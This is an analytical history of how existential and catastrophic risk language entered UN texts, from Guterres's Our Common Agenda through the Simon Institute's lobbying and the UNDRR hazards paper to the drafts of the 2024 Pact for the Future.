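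The UN asked Ord, among other outside experts, for advice. He stressed that "future generations" does not simply mean young people. He also argued that international institutions should start to address risks even worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Guterres makes both points in the report. The first is weak evidence of Ord's influence, because Ban had drawn the same distinction in 2013. Ban barely mentioned extinction, though, so the second is stronger evidence.

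After publication, Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many proposals on future generations and existential risk in one UN report. If his surprise was genuine, he probably had little control over the final text.

Lynch reported in *DevExplains* (2022), an article for the development news site Devex, that the drafting team worked under Volker Türk, then an adviser to Guterres and later the UN's human rights chief. A UN insider told him that some contributors were inspired by *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a UN agency that defends future generations. Another official later insisted that the book had no influence on Türk, Guterres or the main authors, and that any resemblance was coincidental. The two sources could both be right if the novel inspired only junior contributors. One of them may also have been wrong, which is a reason to be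 careful with anonymous accounts of what inspired the report.

### Where the words appear

"Existential" occurs five times in the report's 131 numbered paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Wording | What Guterres is discussing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | disinformation "is an existential risk to humanity" | trust in facts and science |
| 60 | "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats" | crises that may follow COVID-19 |
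| 97 | "Some are even existential" | global risks, with nuclear extinction as the example |
| 97 | "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" | technology, climate change and diseases from animals |
| 98 | "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" | the need to define and identify such risks |

"Catastrophic" also occurs five times. Two are in the phrases from paragraphs 97 and 98, and two are in paragraph 56, where Guterres says the UN will report regularly on "catastrophic risks" and help others prepare for them. The fifth describes the current loss of biodiversity. "Long-termism" appears once, also in paragraph 56, where the aim is to help governments "enhance long-termism, forward action and adaptability".

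The first use in paragraph 97 is the closest to Bostrom's meaning. Guterres writes that humanity "acquired the power to bring about its own extinction" with the nuclear age. Ord makes the same argument in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but the sentence could easily have come from the UN's own disarmament texts, since the General Assembly had warned of "self-extinction" in 1978.

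The phrase "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential" is better evidence of contact with researchers. It ranks disasters by severity and puts existential ones at the top, as those researchers do, whereas earlier UN texts usually applied one strong adjective to a single danger. Guterres does not define the categories. He says an effort to define them is "warranted", but that the world cannot wait for agreed definitions before acting.

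In the passage on disinformation, Guterres counts the ability to spread falsehoods on a large scale and discredit scientifically established facts as an existential risk in itself. He doesn't explain how this could lead to extinction or a permanent collapse. A researcher might reasonably call disinformation a risk factor, meaning that it makes other catastrophes more likely by weakening the response to them, but the report doesn't make that claim. Some longtermists who otherwise welcomed the report considered the sentence a misuse of the term "existential risk".

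The use in paragraph 26, on public trust, is the loosest of the five and also the only one that asserts a specific existential risk without a qualifier such as "even" or "potentially". One likely explanation is that different people drafted different chapters, and that any expert advice on existential risk reached those who wrote the fourth chapter, which contains the other four uses, but not those who wrote about public trust. An adviser with a say over the whole text would probably have objected to paragraph 26.

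Guterres had called climate change a "direct existential threat" in 2018, but the report's section on climate does not use the word "existential". It refers to a "suicidal war against nature" and to thresholds that could take centuries or millennia to reverse. Paragraph 97 lists climate change as one of several developments that make existential risks possible, a more cautious claim than the one in his speeches. The report's summary says more bluntly that the effects of a changing climate "threaten our very existence".

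The report also doesn't name AI in its list of possible extreme events. Paragraph 99 names a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack, a nuclear event and an environmental disaster, and ends with "technological or scientific developments gone awry", the only item that could cover AI. Three months earlier, the Millennium Project had explicitly warned of losing control over AI, and FLI had spent years on the subject. Elsewhere in the report, Guterres lists AI with gene editing among technologies that humanity will have to manage over several lifetimes, calls for limits on autonomous weapons, and suggests regulating AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values". AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making systems pursue the goals that people intend, but the word is common enough in diplomacy that this may be coincidence.

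### What Guterres proposed

Guterres made these proposals on major risks and future generations:

- a Futures Laboratory to assess the future effects of major UN policies and bring together the organisation's work on foresight and catastrophic risks
- a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report for member states every five years
- an Emergency Platform, a set of standing arrangements for bringing governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and experts together in a complex global crisis
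- a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would represent people born over the coming century
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that had been idle since 1994, when the last territory under its supervision became independent
- a Declaration on Future Generations.

In the report, Guterres also proposed a UN youth office, a revived scientific advisory board, an advisory group of local and regional governments, and a summit every two years between the G20 and the UN's Economic and Social Council. A High-level Advisory Board of former leaders would recommend reforms, and governments would then meet at a Summit of the Future. Guterres wanted to hold the summit in September 2023, but governments later postponed it by a year.

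The Emergency Platform was Guterres's most concrete answer to extreme risks. He wanted the response to be "agnostic" about the kind of crisis, because nobody can know which one will come next. The platform would have no permanent staff or membership. It would start automatically once a crisis reached a certain scale, and governments would agree in advance who should take part, how to pay for it and when to close it. This design fits a severe pandemic or a financial crash reasonably well, but it seems less suited to a risk that could kill everyone, since most of the useful work on such a risk has to happen before the crisis starts. Guterres offered mainly the five-yearly report for that work, and he left open what governments should do with its findings.

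Several of the proposals for future generations predated Our Common Agenda. Guterres credits Ban's 2013 report with the idea of an envoy, and writes that earlier commissions, secretaries-general and member states had suggested a new purpose for the Trusteeship Council. He also wanted the declaration to build on UNESCO's 1997 text. Researchers on existential risk may have helped to revive these ideas but did not invent them. Their influence, if visible at all, is in the few paragraphs that introduce the section on major risks.

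### Two accounts of where the idea came from

The most direct account of the researchers' role comes from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which wrote in 2022 that Ord, together with people from CSER and FLI, had helped to bring two ideas into the report: existential risk and "intergenerational global public goods". It said their personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office made this possible.

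The institute was reasonably well placed to know what these people had done, because it worked with CSER and knew researchers at Oxford. But it launched only in 2021, was based in Geneva, and doesn't claim to have taken part in the drafting. It names no official, date or document. It could have known that Ord spoke to someone in Guterres's office without knowing what the drafters did with his advice.

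The institute also had a reason to present the episode favourably. It made the claim in a review of its first year, published on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has funded much of the research on existential risk. The review was partly an appeal for money, and the institute said it could use about $4 million by 2025. It also reported that a grantmaker would have paid about $50,000 for a diplomatic dinner that had cost less than $7,000. The institute credits other people with *Our Common Agenda*, which makes the claim less self-serving, but the story still helped its case that longtermists could influence the UN and should pay for more such work.

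Half of the claim can be checked against the report. Guterres writes about existential risks and refers repeatedly to "global public goods", but the phrase "intergenerational global public goods" does not appear. The idea is arguably present, because he connects public goods, major risks and people not yet born. But "global public goods" was a familiar term at the UN long before Ord offered advice, so its use is weak evidence of his influence. The institute may have described what the researchers recommended and assumed that the drafters had adopted all of it.

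UN officials gave Lynch a different account in December 2022. In his paraphrase, they said the organisation had been "doing longtermism well before it was a thing". They cited the Charter's promise to succeeding generations, hundreds of General Assembly resolutions, and governments that already had institutions for the future, such as Finland, whose parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993. They also wanted to distance themselves from effective altruism. One official said the Futures Lab would plan five to ten years ahead, not thousands or millions.

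Officials who worked on the report would have known far more about the drafting than anyone in Geneva, but Lynch does not name them, and it is unclear how many were involved. They also had an obvious motive to play down any connection to longtermists. Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known donor to effective altruism, had just been indicted for fraud after his cryptocurrency business collapsed. An official who had welcomed longtermists' advice in early 2021 might reasonably have preferred to talk about the Charter by the end of 2022.

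The officials' explanation also covers only part of the text. The Charter, Ban's report and UNESCO's declaration explain the passages on future generations well, but not why Guterres wrote of "global catastrophic" and "existential" risks as a ranked series, or why he wanted the UN to define them. Lynch reports that the officials traced the defence of future people's interests to the Charter, but not that anyone denied taking advice on existential risk. He also writes that Ord "has advised the U.N. on its strategy for the future".

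The two accounts are therefore compatible. Concern for future generations had a long history at the UN, and Ord and probably others encouraged Guterres's staff to connect it with existential risk. Their advice may have introduced the terms, or it may have given officials the confidence to use terms they already knew from UNDP's report or the press. Neither account includes a draft or dated submission that would show which. How much the advice mattered compared with the pandemic is a separate question.

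The role of William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future*, is less clear. An interviewer asked him about his involvement in the report, but the question is poor evidence that he contributed. In the published extracts, he discusses the UN's power to bring governments together and slowing down dangerous areas of AI, and does not describe any contribution to the report.

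### The charge that longtermism serves vested interests

The most pointed public criticism came in 2022. The Carnegie Council's *Long-termism*, by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, calls longtermism "an ethical Trojan horse" and says it runs through *Our Common Agenda*. Kaspersen and Wallach ran an initiative on AI and equality at the council, an ethics institute in New York, and were mainly concerned with technology that was already doing harm.

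Kaspersen and Wallach begin with trade-offs. Nearly everyone agrees that future people matter, but that agreement does not settle how much the living should give up for them, how speculative a threat can be and still justify sacrifices, or who decides. Money spent preparing for future pandemics cannot be spent treating today's diseases. They worry that appealing language about the future lets people avoid these questions and treat one contested moral theory as common sense.

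Kaspersen and Wallach then describe who might benefit. Their example is a billionaire who has invested in a technology that causes harm now and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating the present harms would reduce the billionaire's profits. The billionaire can fund thinkers who concentrate on the distant danger, so that the public believes someone is dealing with the "really 'big' threat" and worries less about the rest. Kaspersen and Wallach think this is already happening in AI, where they say institutes studying existential risk get much of their money from the same billionaires who are pursuing advanced systems. They do not accuse Guterres of intending this, but they fear that others will use his words, particularly the phrase "enhance long-termism", to justify it.

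Guterres's long-termism is much weaker than MacAskill's. He uses the word once, in a sentence about helping officials plan ahead, where it seems to mean little more than the opposite of short-termism. He never argues that the number of possible future people outweighs the claims of those alive. He uses "future generations" to mean mostly the 10.9 billion people demographers expect to be born this century.

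Most of the report is about present needs. Guterres calls for basic social protection for the four billion people without it, and for a plan to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world against COVID-19. He criticises technology companies for making "outsized profits" without matching responsibilities, and wants rules on surveillance, online harassment and misleading content. Preparing for disasters can also help people alive today. Guterres cites an estimate that a $50 billion global vaccination drive could save half a million lives in 2021 and add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025.

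The reply works well against the claim that longtermism runs through the whole report, but less well against the worry about trade-offs. Guterres argues that the cost of preparing for serious risks "pales in comparison" with the cost of failure, but he does not consider how likely the risks are or how much preparation would be enough. He also says that governments should act before they have agreed what counts as existential, which could justify a great deal of spending on speculative threats. The passage on disinformation shows how easily the category of existential risk can stretch. He does say that action must respect "the dignity of human life", which would rule out some sacrifices, though not a gradual shift of money and attention.

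Some governments had a similar suspicion for more practical reasons. According to Lynch, several low- and middle-income countries saw the initiative as a way to rebrand existing programmes and draw attention away from rich countries' failure to pay for climate action and the Sustainable Development Goals. Guterres's many pages on poverty and vaccines do not fully resolve this concern, because he could promise attention to present needs but could not make rich governments pay for them.

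## The advocacy campaign and the UN disaster risk office, 2021 to 2023

Before *Our Common Agenda*, researchers who wanted the UN to take human extinction seriously had few obvious places to send their ideas. In May 2021, Rios Rojas (2021) told a UN meeting on science and technology that CSER studied "events that could lead to human extinction or civilization collapse". She recommended that governments set up global mechanisms to monitor the unintended catastrophic consequences of new technologies, but no UN office was required to act on her advice.

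Guterres's report changed this four months later. It contained 69 proposals, and someone in the UN system would have to develop each one that went forward. Advocates could now approach the office responsible for a proposal and offer to help.

### The Simon Institute's plan

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance left the fullest record of how a small group tried to use these openings. In July 2022 SI, as the institute calls itself for short, wrote a ten-page plan for influencing the follow-up to the report. It judged 15 of the 69 proposals relevant to its work, two fewer than it had counted that spring, and gave seven of them priority:

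| Opening | What the institute wanted | Planned effort |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism | recommendations that take the long term into account, and a lasting relationship with the board | high |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | an accurate account of global catastrophic and existential risks | high |
| Global Digital Compact | a passage on the safety of very advanced AI | low to medium |
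| Declaration on Future Generations | coverage of both classes of risk, and of people born up to and beyond 2100 | low to medium |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | a mandate that mentions these risks and the unborn | low |
| Summit of the Future | a retreat for allied groups, which it thought about 60 per cent likely | undecided |
| World Social Summit 2025 | influence on the goals that will follow those for 2030 | undecided |

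The institute wanted to keep the report's language on existential risk and future generations intact. It feared that if the process went badly, the ideas might become "diluted, politicized, stigmatized, or instrumentalized for other ends". It also wanted to keep the two subjects together because it thought governments might otherwise treat future generations superficially and neglect existential risk altogether.

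The institute would mostly use ordinary lobbying methods, such as writing expert papers and submissions, briefing officials, and holding dinners with influential people and retreats for allied organisations. CSER and two other research groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Legal Priorities Project, would help to draft or review much of the written work, so that a UN office could deal with one intermediary instead of several unfamiliar academics. Officials had reasons to accept this help. The institute noted that the Secretary-General's executive office had limited capacity to prepare the summit, and said that the office had asked for contributions.

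The plan was much weaker on winning government support. The institute admitted that no country had clearly emerged to champion Guterres's agenda, and that Russia was already worried that "selected elites" might set the summit's agenda in place of member states. The plan's table has a column for winning diplomatic support, and the entries for the top five openings are all "TBD". The institute did intend to build an alliance of states, mainly from the global South, but in July 2022 it had far more to offer the people who write Secretariat texts than those who negotiate resolutions.

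### A small budget

The institute began with little money. In its first year it submitted six proposals totalling about $600,000 to EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement, and received $46,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on existential risk, rejected an application without comment. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, found the institute promising but thought its record was too short for a recommendation.

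According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, the main worry was that clumsy lobbying could do harm, and that an organisation would be harder to shut down than a two-person project. The funders paid for a minimal version of the institute until March 2022. In return, the institute agreed not to seek grants above 100,000 Swiss francs elsewhere before then.

Most of the first year's income came from other sources. The international law division of the Swiss government agreed to a grant of 50,000 francs for work on existential risk governance, a Geneva partnership between scientists and policymakers agreed to 30,000 francs for an exercise on pandemics, and private donors gave about 68,000. With sums this small, it is hard to argue that a rich movement simply bought access to the UN in 2021. The institute applied for larger grants in early 2022, including one from the FTX Future Fund,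 and later announced that it had secured about two years of funding, without naming the donors.

A reader of the institute's fundraising appeal asked how much $4 million would improve *Our Common Agenda*, and how much public spending the agenda would then affect. The institute thanked the reader and said it had not found time for a full reply. The questions were fair but probably impossible to answer in 2022, when nobody knew which of Guterres's proposals governments would accept.

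### The board, the briefs and the risk report

Guterres appointed the Advisory Board in March 2022, with former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven as co-chairs. The UN University's Centre for Policy Research served as its secretariat. SI had better access to this process than to any of the others, because one of its founders, Maxime Stauffer, was to work with the centre as a research fellow. SI planned a paper and a briefing on "future-proofing" the board's recommendations, a similar paper on *Our Common Agenda*, and a report on the safe governance of advanced AI.

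The board published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* in April 2023. The last of its six proposed "shifts" was anticipatory action on transnational risks, including those from AI and biological hazards. This matched what the institute wanted fairly well, but a board of former leaders might have written it without any help, a few months after ChatGPT came out and three years into a pandemic. Most of the report covered other subjects, such as development finance, the environment and Security Council reform. A formal post at the centre is good evidence that the institute could get its papers read, but not that those papers changed the board's recommendations.

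Guterres's office then issued eleven policy briefs between March and September 2023 to prepare governments for the summit. The first, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, argued for the envoy, the declaration and a permanent forum where governments would discuss the subject. All three ideas predate the institute, though researchers at Oxford had published a brief on a declaration two months earlier.

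The second brief, on the Emergency Platform, dealt with "complex global shocks", a term broad enough to include a severe financial crisis. For advocates who wanted the UN to treat existential risks as a separate class, this was close to the dilution that the institute had feared. But the term was useful to Guterres because governments were more likely to discuss who would coordinate the next pandemic response than what might cause human extinction. In a later brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, he called nuclear weapons an existential threat to humanity. That wording owes more to decades of disarmament diplomacy than to advocacy in Geneva.

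The global risk report took longest. The institute hoped it would replace the annual risk report of the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, and shape how governments understood existential risk. It planned to contribute through the Secretary-General's executive office and through UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office. The UN published its Global Risk Report in July 2025, almost four years after Guterres had promised one. The report drew on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, who assessed 28 risks and how ready international institutions were for them. Respondents thought misinformation was among the risks the world was least prepared for.

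The method closely resembles that of the World Economic Forum, which also bases its report on a large opinion survey. A survey can show officials what worries well-informed people, but those people have never seen a global catastrophe, and their answers reveal little about how likely one is. Ranking risks by importance and readiness also does not separate disasters that humanity could survive from those it could not. The 2025 report therefore did not really meet Guterres's request for a definition of existential risks. UNDRR came closest to providing one.

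### How existential risk became a kind of hazard

UNDRR, based in Geneva, helps governments carry out the Sendai Framework. Its interest in existential risk is unusually easy to trace. In 2021 the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and CSER held their workshops for researchers and policy specialists. The Simon Institute reported that UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, said afterwards that they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. The July 2022 plan then listed a joint paper with both organisations. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) appeared in mid-2023 and was largely the paper the plan had described.

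Four of the seven authors came from the Simon Institute and CSER, and one each from UNDRR, the Science Council and University College London. The Simon Institute also paid for the literature review and expert survey on which the paper relies, as the acknowledgements disclose. UNDRR published the paper, so it is a UN document, but advocates had helped to propose, pay for and write it.

Stauffer and colleagues quote Guterres's call to define existential risks as one of the needs their 2023 paper addresses. If Ord and others helped put existential risk into *Our Common Agenda*, researchers helped create the request that their colleagues were now meeting. In that case, the paper is not independent evidence of demand from within the UN. Such requests are not improper, since officials often ask for more from people whose first advice they found useful.

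Stauffer and colleagues define an existential risk as an event that could cause "the extinction of humanity or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". They define a global catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or alter humanity's future course, but would still allow recovery. They concede that the 10 per cent figure is arbitrary and mention that other researchers prefer 25 per cent.

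For comparison, they put the death toll of COVID-19 at between 6 and 20 million, and say that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times worse. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is more than 100 times the lower figure but only 40 times the higher one.

The most important change from Bostrom's definition is that the new one drops humanity's "potential". A peaceful civilisation without advanced technology, the case that troubled Cremer and Kemp, would no longer count as a catastrophe, because it involves neither extinction nor collapse. They had wanted researchers to study how extinction or collapse might happen separately from the ethical question of what would be lost, and the new definition mostly separates the two. Someone must still judge what counts as a collapse and when it is irreversible, but disaster officials are used to making such judgements.

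The next step was to fit the subject into the categories disaster specialists already use. They treat risk as a product of hazard (such as a virus), exposure (the people and property in its way) and vulnerability (whatever makes them easier to harm). UNDRR and the Science Council had already listed 302 hazards in eight types, from 88 biological hazards to eight societal ones. Stauffer and colleagues asked which of the 302 could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe.

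They sent a survey to expert groups linked to UNDRR and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents who thought it had "escalation potential", leaving out any hazard with fewer than five answers. All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict said yes. Flash floods split the experts almost evenly, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no. The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

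- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, other sources of radiation, failures of infrastructure such as power grids, and attacks on internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes.

Respondents also said that two important drivers were missing from the official list altogether, climate change and AI, and the paper adds both.

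Some of the ten hazards clearly belong on the list. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that a nuclear winter could starve up to five billion people, far beyond the 10 per cent threshold. Algal blooms are harder to justify. They can poison fisheries and people who eat shellfish, but the worst outcome the paper describes for them is "a major environmental crisis". For connected devices, it is "significant cybersecurity crises". Neither comes close to the paper's definition of a global catastrophe. The paper gives asteroids as its example of something that could directly cause extinction, but the list includes no asteroid hazard.

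The criterion explains these oddities. Experts can agree that a hazard could escalate without finding that it could kill 800 million people, and respondents may have taken "escalate" to mean simply getting worse. A hazard could also reach full agreement with only a couple of dozen answers, or in principle with five. The paper describes the list as not exhaustive and uses it mainly to find what the hazards have in common, which is a more defensible purpose.

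They identify ten characteristics that the hazards share, such as that they can grow exponentially, overwhelm the usual emergency services, and erode the trust that countries need to cooperate. They match each characteristic with a weakness in how governments manage risk and a past disaster that exposed it. The slow response to Ebola in West Africa illustrates poor preparedness, and Hurricane Katrina illustrates overwhelmed capacity. They recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" measures that stop a disaster from growing, planning for the worst hazards as well as the most frequent ones, and giving responsibility to the centre of government, because emergency agencies are already busy.

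The examples are a little awkward because, as the paper acknowledges, none of those disasters was a global catastrophe. But an official can act on this advice without any view about the far future. A ministry can check whether it has enough food reserves for a volcanic winter, but has no way to check whether it is protecting humanity's long-term potential.

Some of the paper's strongest language is about AI. Stauffer and colleagues call it "an existential risk in and of itself" and mention systems that might develop a drive for self-preservation. For the first claim they cite another study by the Simon Institute, so the institute was more or less citing itself, but a reader who saw the claim under UNDRR's logo might reasonably take it for the UN's own finding. The paper cites plenty of outside research for its other points about AI, and the survey respondents had raised the subject themselves.

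Including war was bolder, because governments had excluded armed conflict from the Sendai process. UNDRR and the Science Council had since added conflict to their technical list of hazards, and the 2023 paper placed it among the ten worst. The paper could include war because it did not need government approval, which also meant that no government was obliged to accept it.

### What the Sendai review took from this work

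The institute's other contribution to UNDRR was the study that the paper cites. Governments were due to review the Sendai Framework in May 2023, halfway to its end date of 2030, and UNDRR collected submissions beforehand. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) is a web page with the summary of a 61-page study on biotechnology and AI. The study's central claim for UN purposes is that existential risk is "within the scope of the Sendai Framework".

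The framework's wording is broad enough to make the claim plausible, but governments had not discussed extinction when they wrote it. UNDRR listed the study on its site as one of the submissions to the review, which does not mean that the office, let alone the member states, accepted the interpretation.

The official summary for governments, UN General Assembly's *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023), is dated 31 January, before the institute's study came out on 13 March. Although it carries the General Assembly's name, the summary is a Secretariat text. UNDRR drew on consultations in 75 countries and submissions from 25 UN bodies, 26 groups of stakeholders and many others. It may also have seen a draft of the study, but that would have been one of a great many documents.

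Two passages in the summary resemble the researchers' language. Paragraph 60 says that "the complexity of global catastrophic risk is overwhelming conventional governance systems", then mentions the danger of breaching planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists think the Earth's natural systems stay stable. Paragraph 117 refers to "the existential threat of climate change".

The second passage repeats what Guterres had been saying since 2018. The first is more interesting, because "global catastrophic risk" is a researchers' term and the summary uses it without explanation. The Simon Institute's study is probably not the source, since it dealt with AI and biotechnology, and that paragraph mentions neither. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh had combined global catastrophic risk with planetary boundaries in a 2014 paper, and Thomas Cernev of CSER did so again in a background paper for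 UNDRR's 2022 global assessment. Cernev's paper is the more likely source, though UNDRR's staff could have combined the two ideas themselves.

None of this appears in the summary's recommendations, which are that governments should improve their data, spend more on prevention, set up early-warning systems and strengthen local planning. They mention AI as a tool that can help analyse risk data. The paragraph on foresight cites Guterres's report, *Our Common Agenda*, which therefore had more visible influence on the review than the study written specially for it.

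Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023) describes delegates in New York that May calling for better governance, investment in resilience and a focus on prevention amid a global "polycrisis". The political declaration they adopted covered the same practical matters as UNDRR's recommendations and did not call for action on existential risk. The hazards paper could not have influenced the declaration because it was completed after the meeting.

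ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, later cited the institute's study in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This was a modest success, since UN texts often cite one another.

### What CSER added in 2025

UNDRR and the Science Council had also commissioned a background review from CSER to inform the hazards paper, but CSER published it two years after that paper. The review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), uses nearly the same definitions and includes the history and discussion of methods that did not fit in the shorter paper.

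Sundaram and Mani acknowledge the field's weaknesses. A database search found 455 publications on "existential risk" up to 2024, and 131 on "global catastrophic risk". Authors in the United States and Britain produced almost two-thirds of the recent literature, and authors in Africa about 1 per cent. This imbalance is a serious problem for anyone who wants 193 governments to adopt the concept as a neutral description of dangers to everyone. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists centres in Kyoto and Beijing as mainly dedicated to them.

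Sundaram and Mani also criticise attempts to estimate the probability of extinction, arguing that the figures are subjective and could lead governments to neglect other hazards. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and unaligned AI is the largest part of that, at one in ten. Sundaram and Mani give the example of volcanoes, for which Ord's estimate this century is one in 10,000, whereas Mani and a colleague put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption at one in six.

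The one in six figure is the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more, while Ord's is the chance that an eruption permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The 1815 eruption of Tambora was about that size and killed far less than 1 per cent of the people then alive. A similar eruption today could still be disastrous for food supplies, so the argument for preparing is sound, but the one in six figure does not show that Ord was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

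The most useful addition for the UN is a survey of which international bodies are responsible for which hazards. These bodies manage hazards one at a time and seldom ask how bad the worst case could be. The best example of coordination is the work on asteroids. After recommendations from a UN committee in 2013, space agencies and observatories set up a warning network and a group to plan missions that could deflect an object. They did this without an agreed definition of existential risk. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid with a more than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, which triggered the network. It worked well, sharing information with governments and organising further observations until scientists could rule out a collision.

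### FTX and the change of vocabulary

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, while the UN was preparing the policy briefs and the Sendai review. His Future Fund had begun making grants for work on AI risk and pandemics only that year, and its staff resigned as the company failed. A court later convicted him of fraud.

The damage at the UN is hard to measure. The clearest evidence is that the officials who spoke to Lynch within weeks of the collapse distanced themselves from effective altruism, but this shows embarrassment at the time more than a lasting change of policy. UNDRR continued its project with the Simon Institute and CSER, and the project's second expert consultation went ahead in March 2023.

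The advocates began changing their language before FTX failed. In the spring of 2022 the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance told effective altruists that it had a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" at the heart of international institutions. By July, four months before the failure, the institute was using the term "long-term governance" in its plan, and it defined this as bringing future generations into policymaking. It also planned studies to test which messages worked.

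The institute had practical reasons for this. In the same spring review, it explained that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to concentrate on progress, and that the proposed solutions often struck them as techno-utopian. Some asked why they should worry about unlikely disasters when so much already happening seemed dangerous. UN bodies also framed their work differently, in terms of security, development, sustainability or human rights, and the institute thought it had to adapt to each. It called COVID-19 and the nuclear fears that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine "a blessing in disguise" because they gave sceptical officials an example of how things could be even worse.

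The FTX bankruptcy therefore probably sped up a change that was already under way. By 2023 Stauffer and colleagues were writing about hazards, cascades and resilience, and made their case without appealing to the number of people who might live in the distant future. Guterres's office preferred "future generations", "foresight" and "complex global shocks", terms officials could defend without mentioning a philosopher or a donor. At least in technical papers, "existential risk" remained in use more than "longtermism" did. UNDRR posted a study with "existential risk" in its title four months after the bankruptcy.

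## The Pact for the Future, draft by draft

The Pact for the Future needed governments' approval, unlike the reports, briefs and studies that officials and advocates had published by 2023. The General Assembly had decided in September 2022 that the Summit of the Future should produce a document "agreed in advance by consensus", so any delegation could try to keep existential risk out of it.

Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia co-facilitated the negotiation and sent out the zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) on 26 January. The draft's second paragraph already mentioned existential risks. According to IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks* (2024), they drew on consultations in December and more than 80 written submissions. With that many contributors, several people could have suggested the wording,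 but the most likely source is Guterres, who had written of "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" in *Our Common Agenda*.

Rev.1 of the *Pact for the Future* (2024) followed in May and Rev.2 of the *Pact for the Future* (2024) in July. The wording on three subjects changed a good deal between January and September:

| Version | Risks to humanity, in the chapeau | Nuclear danger | Emergency Platform |
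|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January | "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks" | nuclear weapons "pose an existential threat to humanity" | governments encourage the Secretary-General to convene one when a shock occurs |
| Rev.1, 14 May | no chapeau | same claim as in January | governments request him to convene them |
| Rev.2, 17 July | "a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks" | a nuclear war "could pose an existential threat" | governments request protocols for convening them |
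| Adopted text, 22 September | "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make" | "could pose", but only in the introduction to the peace chapter | none |

### The sentence on existential risk

The co-facilitators left the chapeau out of Rev.1, and IISD reported that governments would negotiate it later. The sentence in Rev.2 was therefore the first new version since January. Rev.3, which Gertze sent to delegations on 27 August, already had the final wording.

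Removing "potentially" made the language sound stronger but changed the meaning very little, because a risk is by definition something that may not happen. In the zero draft, the word may also have qualified only "catastrophic". The change from "a growing range" to "rising" matters slightly more. "A growing range" suggests that there are more kinds of danger than before, while "rising" suggests that the danger itself is increasing, which is closer to what researchers such as Ord have argued.

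The last addition, "many caused by the choices we make", also fits Ord's view that man-made risks now far exceed natural ones. Its diplomatic advantage was that no delegation had to accept particular blame, because "we" could mean oil producers, nuclear powers, technology companies or everyone alive.

Other edits to the same paragraph made it milder. The zero draft described "a moment of acute global peril", which by July had become "a time of profound global transformation". In Rev.2 the co-facilitators warned that the world risked "tipping irreversibly" into a future of persistent crisis and breakdown. The UN General Assembly adopted the warning without "irreversibly". That word came closest to the academic definition of existential risk, since people could eventually recover from a merely persistent crisis.

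The chapeau neither defines catastrophic or existential risks nor lists any. A few paragraphs later, governments call poverty "the greatest global challenge", a phrase they had already used in the 2030 Agenda. That ranking would seem strange if "existential" were meant in Bostrom's sense, because a real chance of human extinction would presumably be a greater challenge. Most delegations probably used the word loosely. Developing countries also had good reason to defend the sentence on poverty, whatever they thought of the one on risk.

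It is not clear who asked for any of these changes. In the letter accompanying Rev.1 (United Nations, *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future*, 2024), the co-facilitators told delegations that they had worked from a compilation text made after the second reading. In their July letter (United Nations, 2024), they credited feedback from the third reading, which ended on 27 June. They thanked delegations collectively in both letters. The compilation text may show what governments wanted to do with the January sentence, but it predates every later version. The co-facilitators could also have rewritten the sentence without being asked, for style or because the new chapeau was shorter.

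The phrase still survived, which is modest evidence about governments' attitudes. A delegation that strongly disliked it could have proposed "global challenges" instead, which the co-facilitators would have found easy to accept. Either nobody with much influence objected or the objectors had higher priorities, and neither possibility implies much enthusiasm for the idea.

### How the nuclear wording weakened

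January's zero draft would have had governments "reaffirm" that nuclear weapons pose an existential threat to humanity. Its chapeau also warned that the world was closer to a nuclear confrontation than at any time since the Cold War. Rev.1 kept the claim about the weapons and added that only their total elimination could guarantee that nobody would use them. The introduction to its peace chapter referred to threats on land, at sea, in the air, in outer space and in cyberspace, "some of which" were existential.

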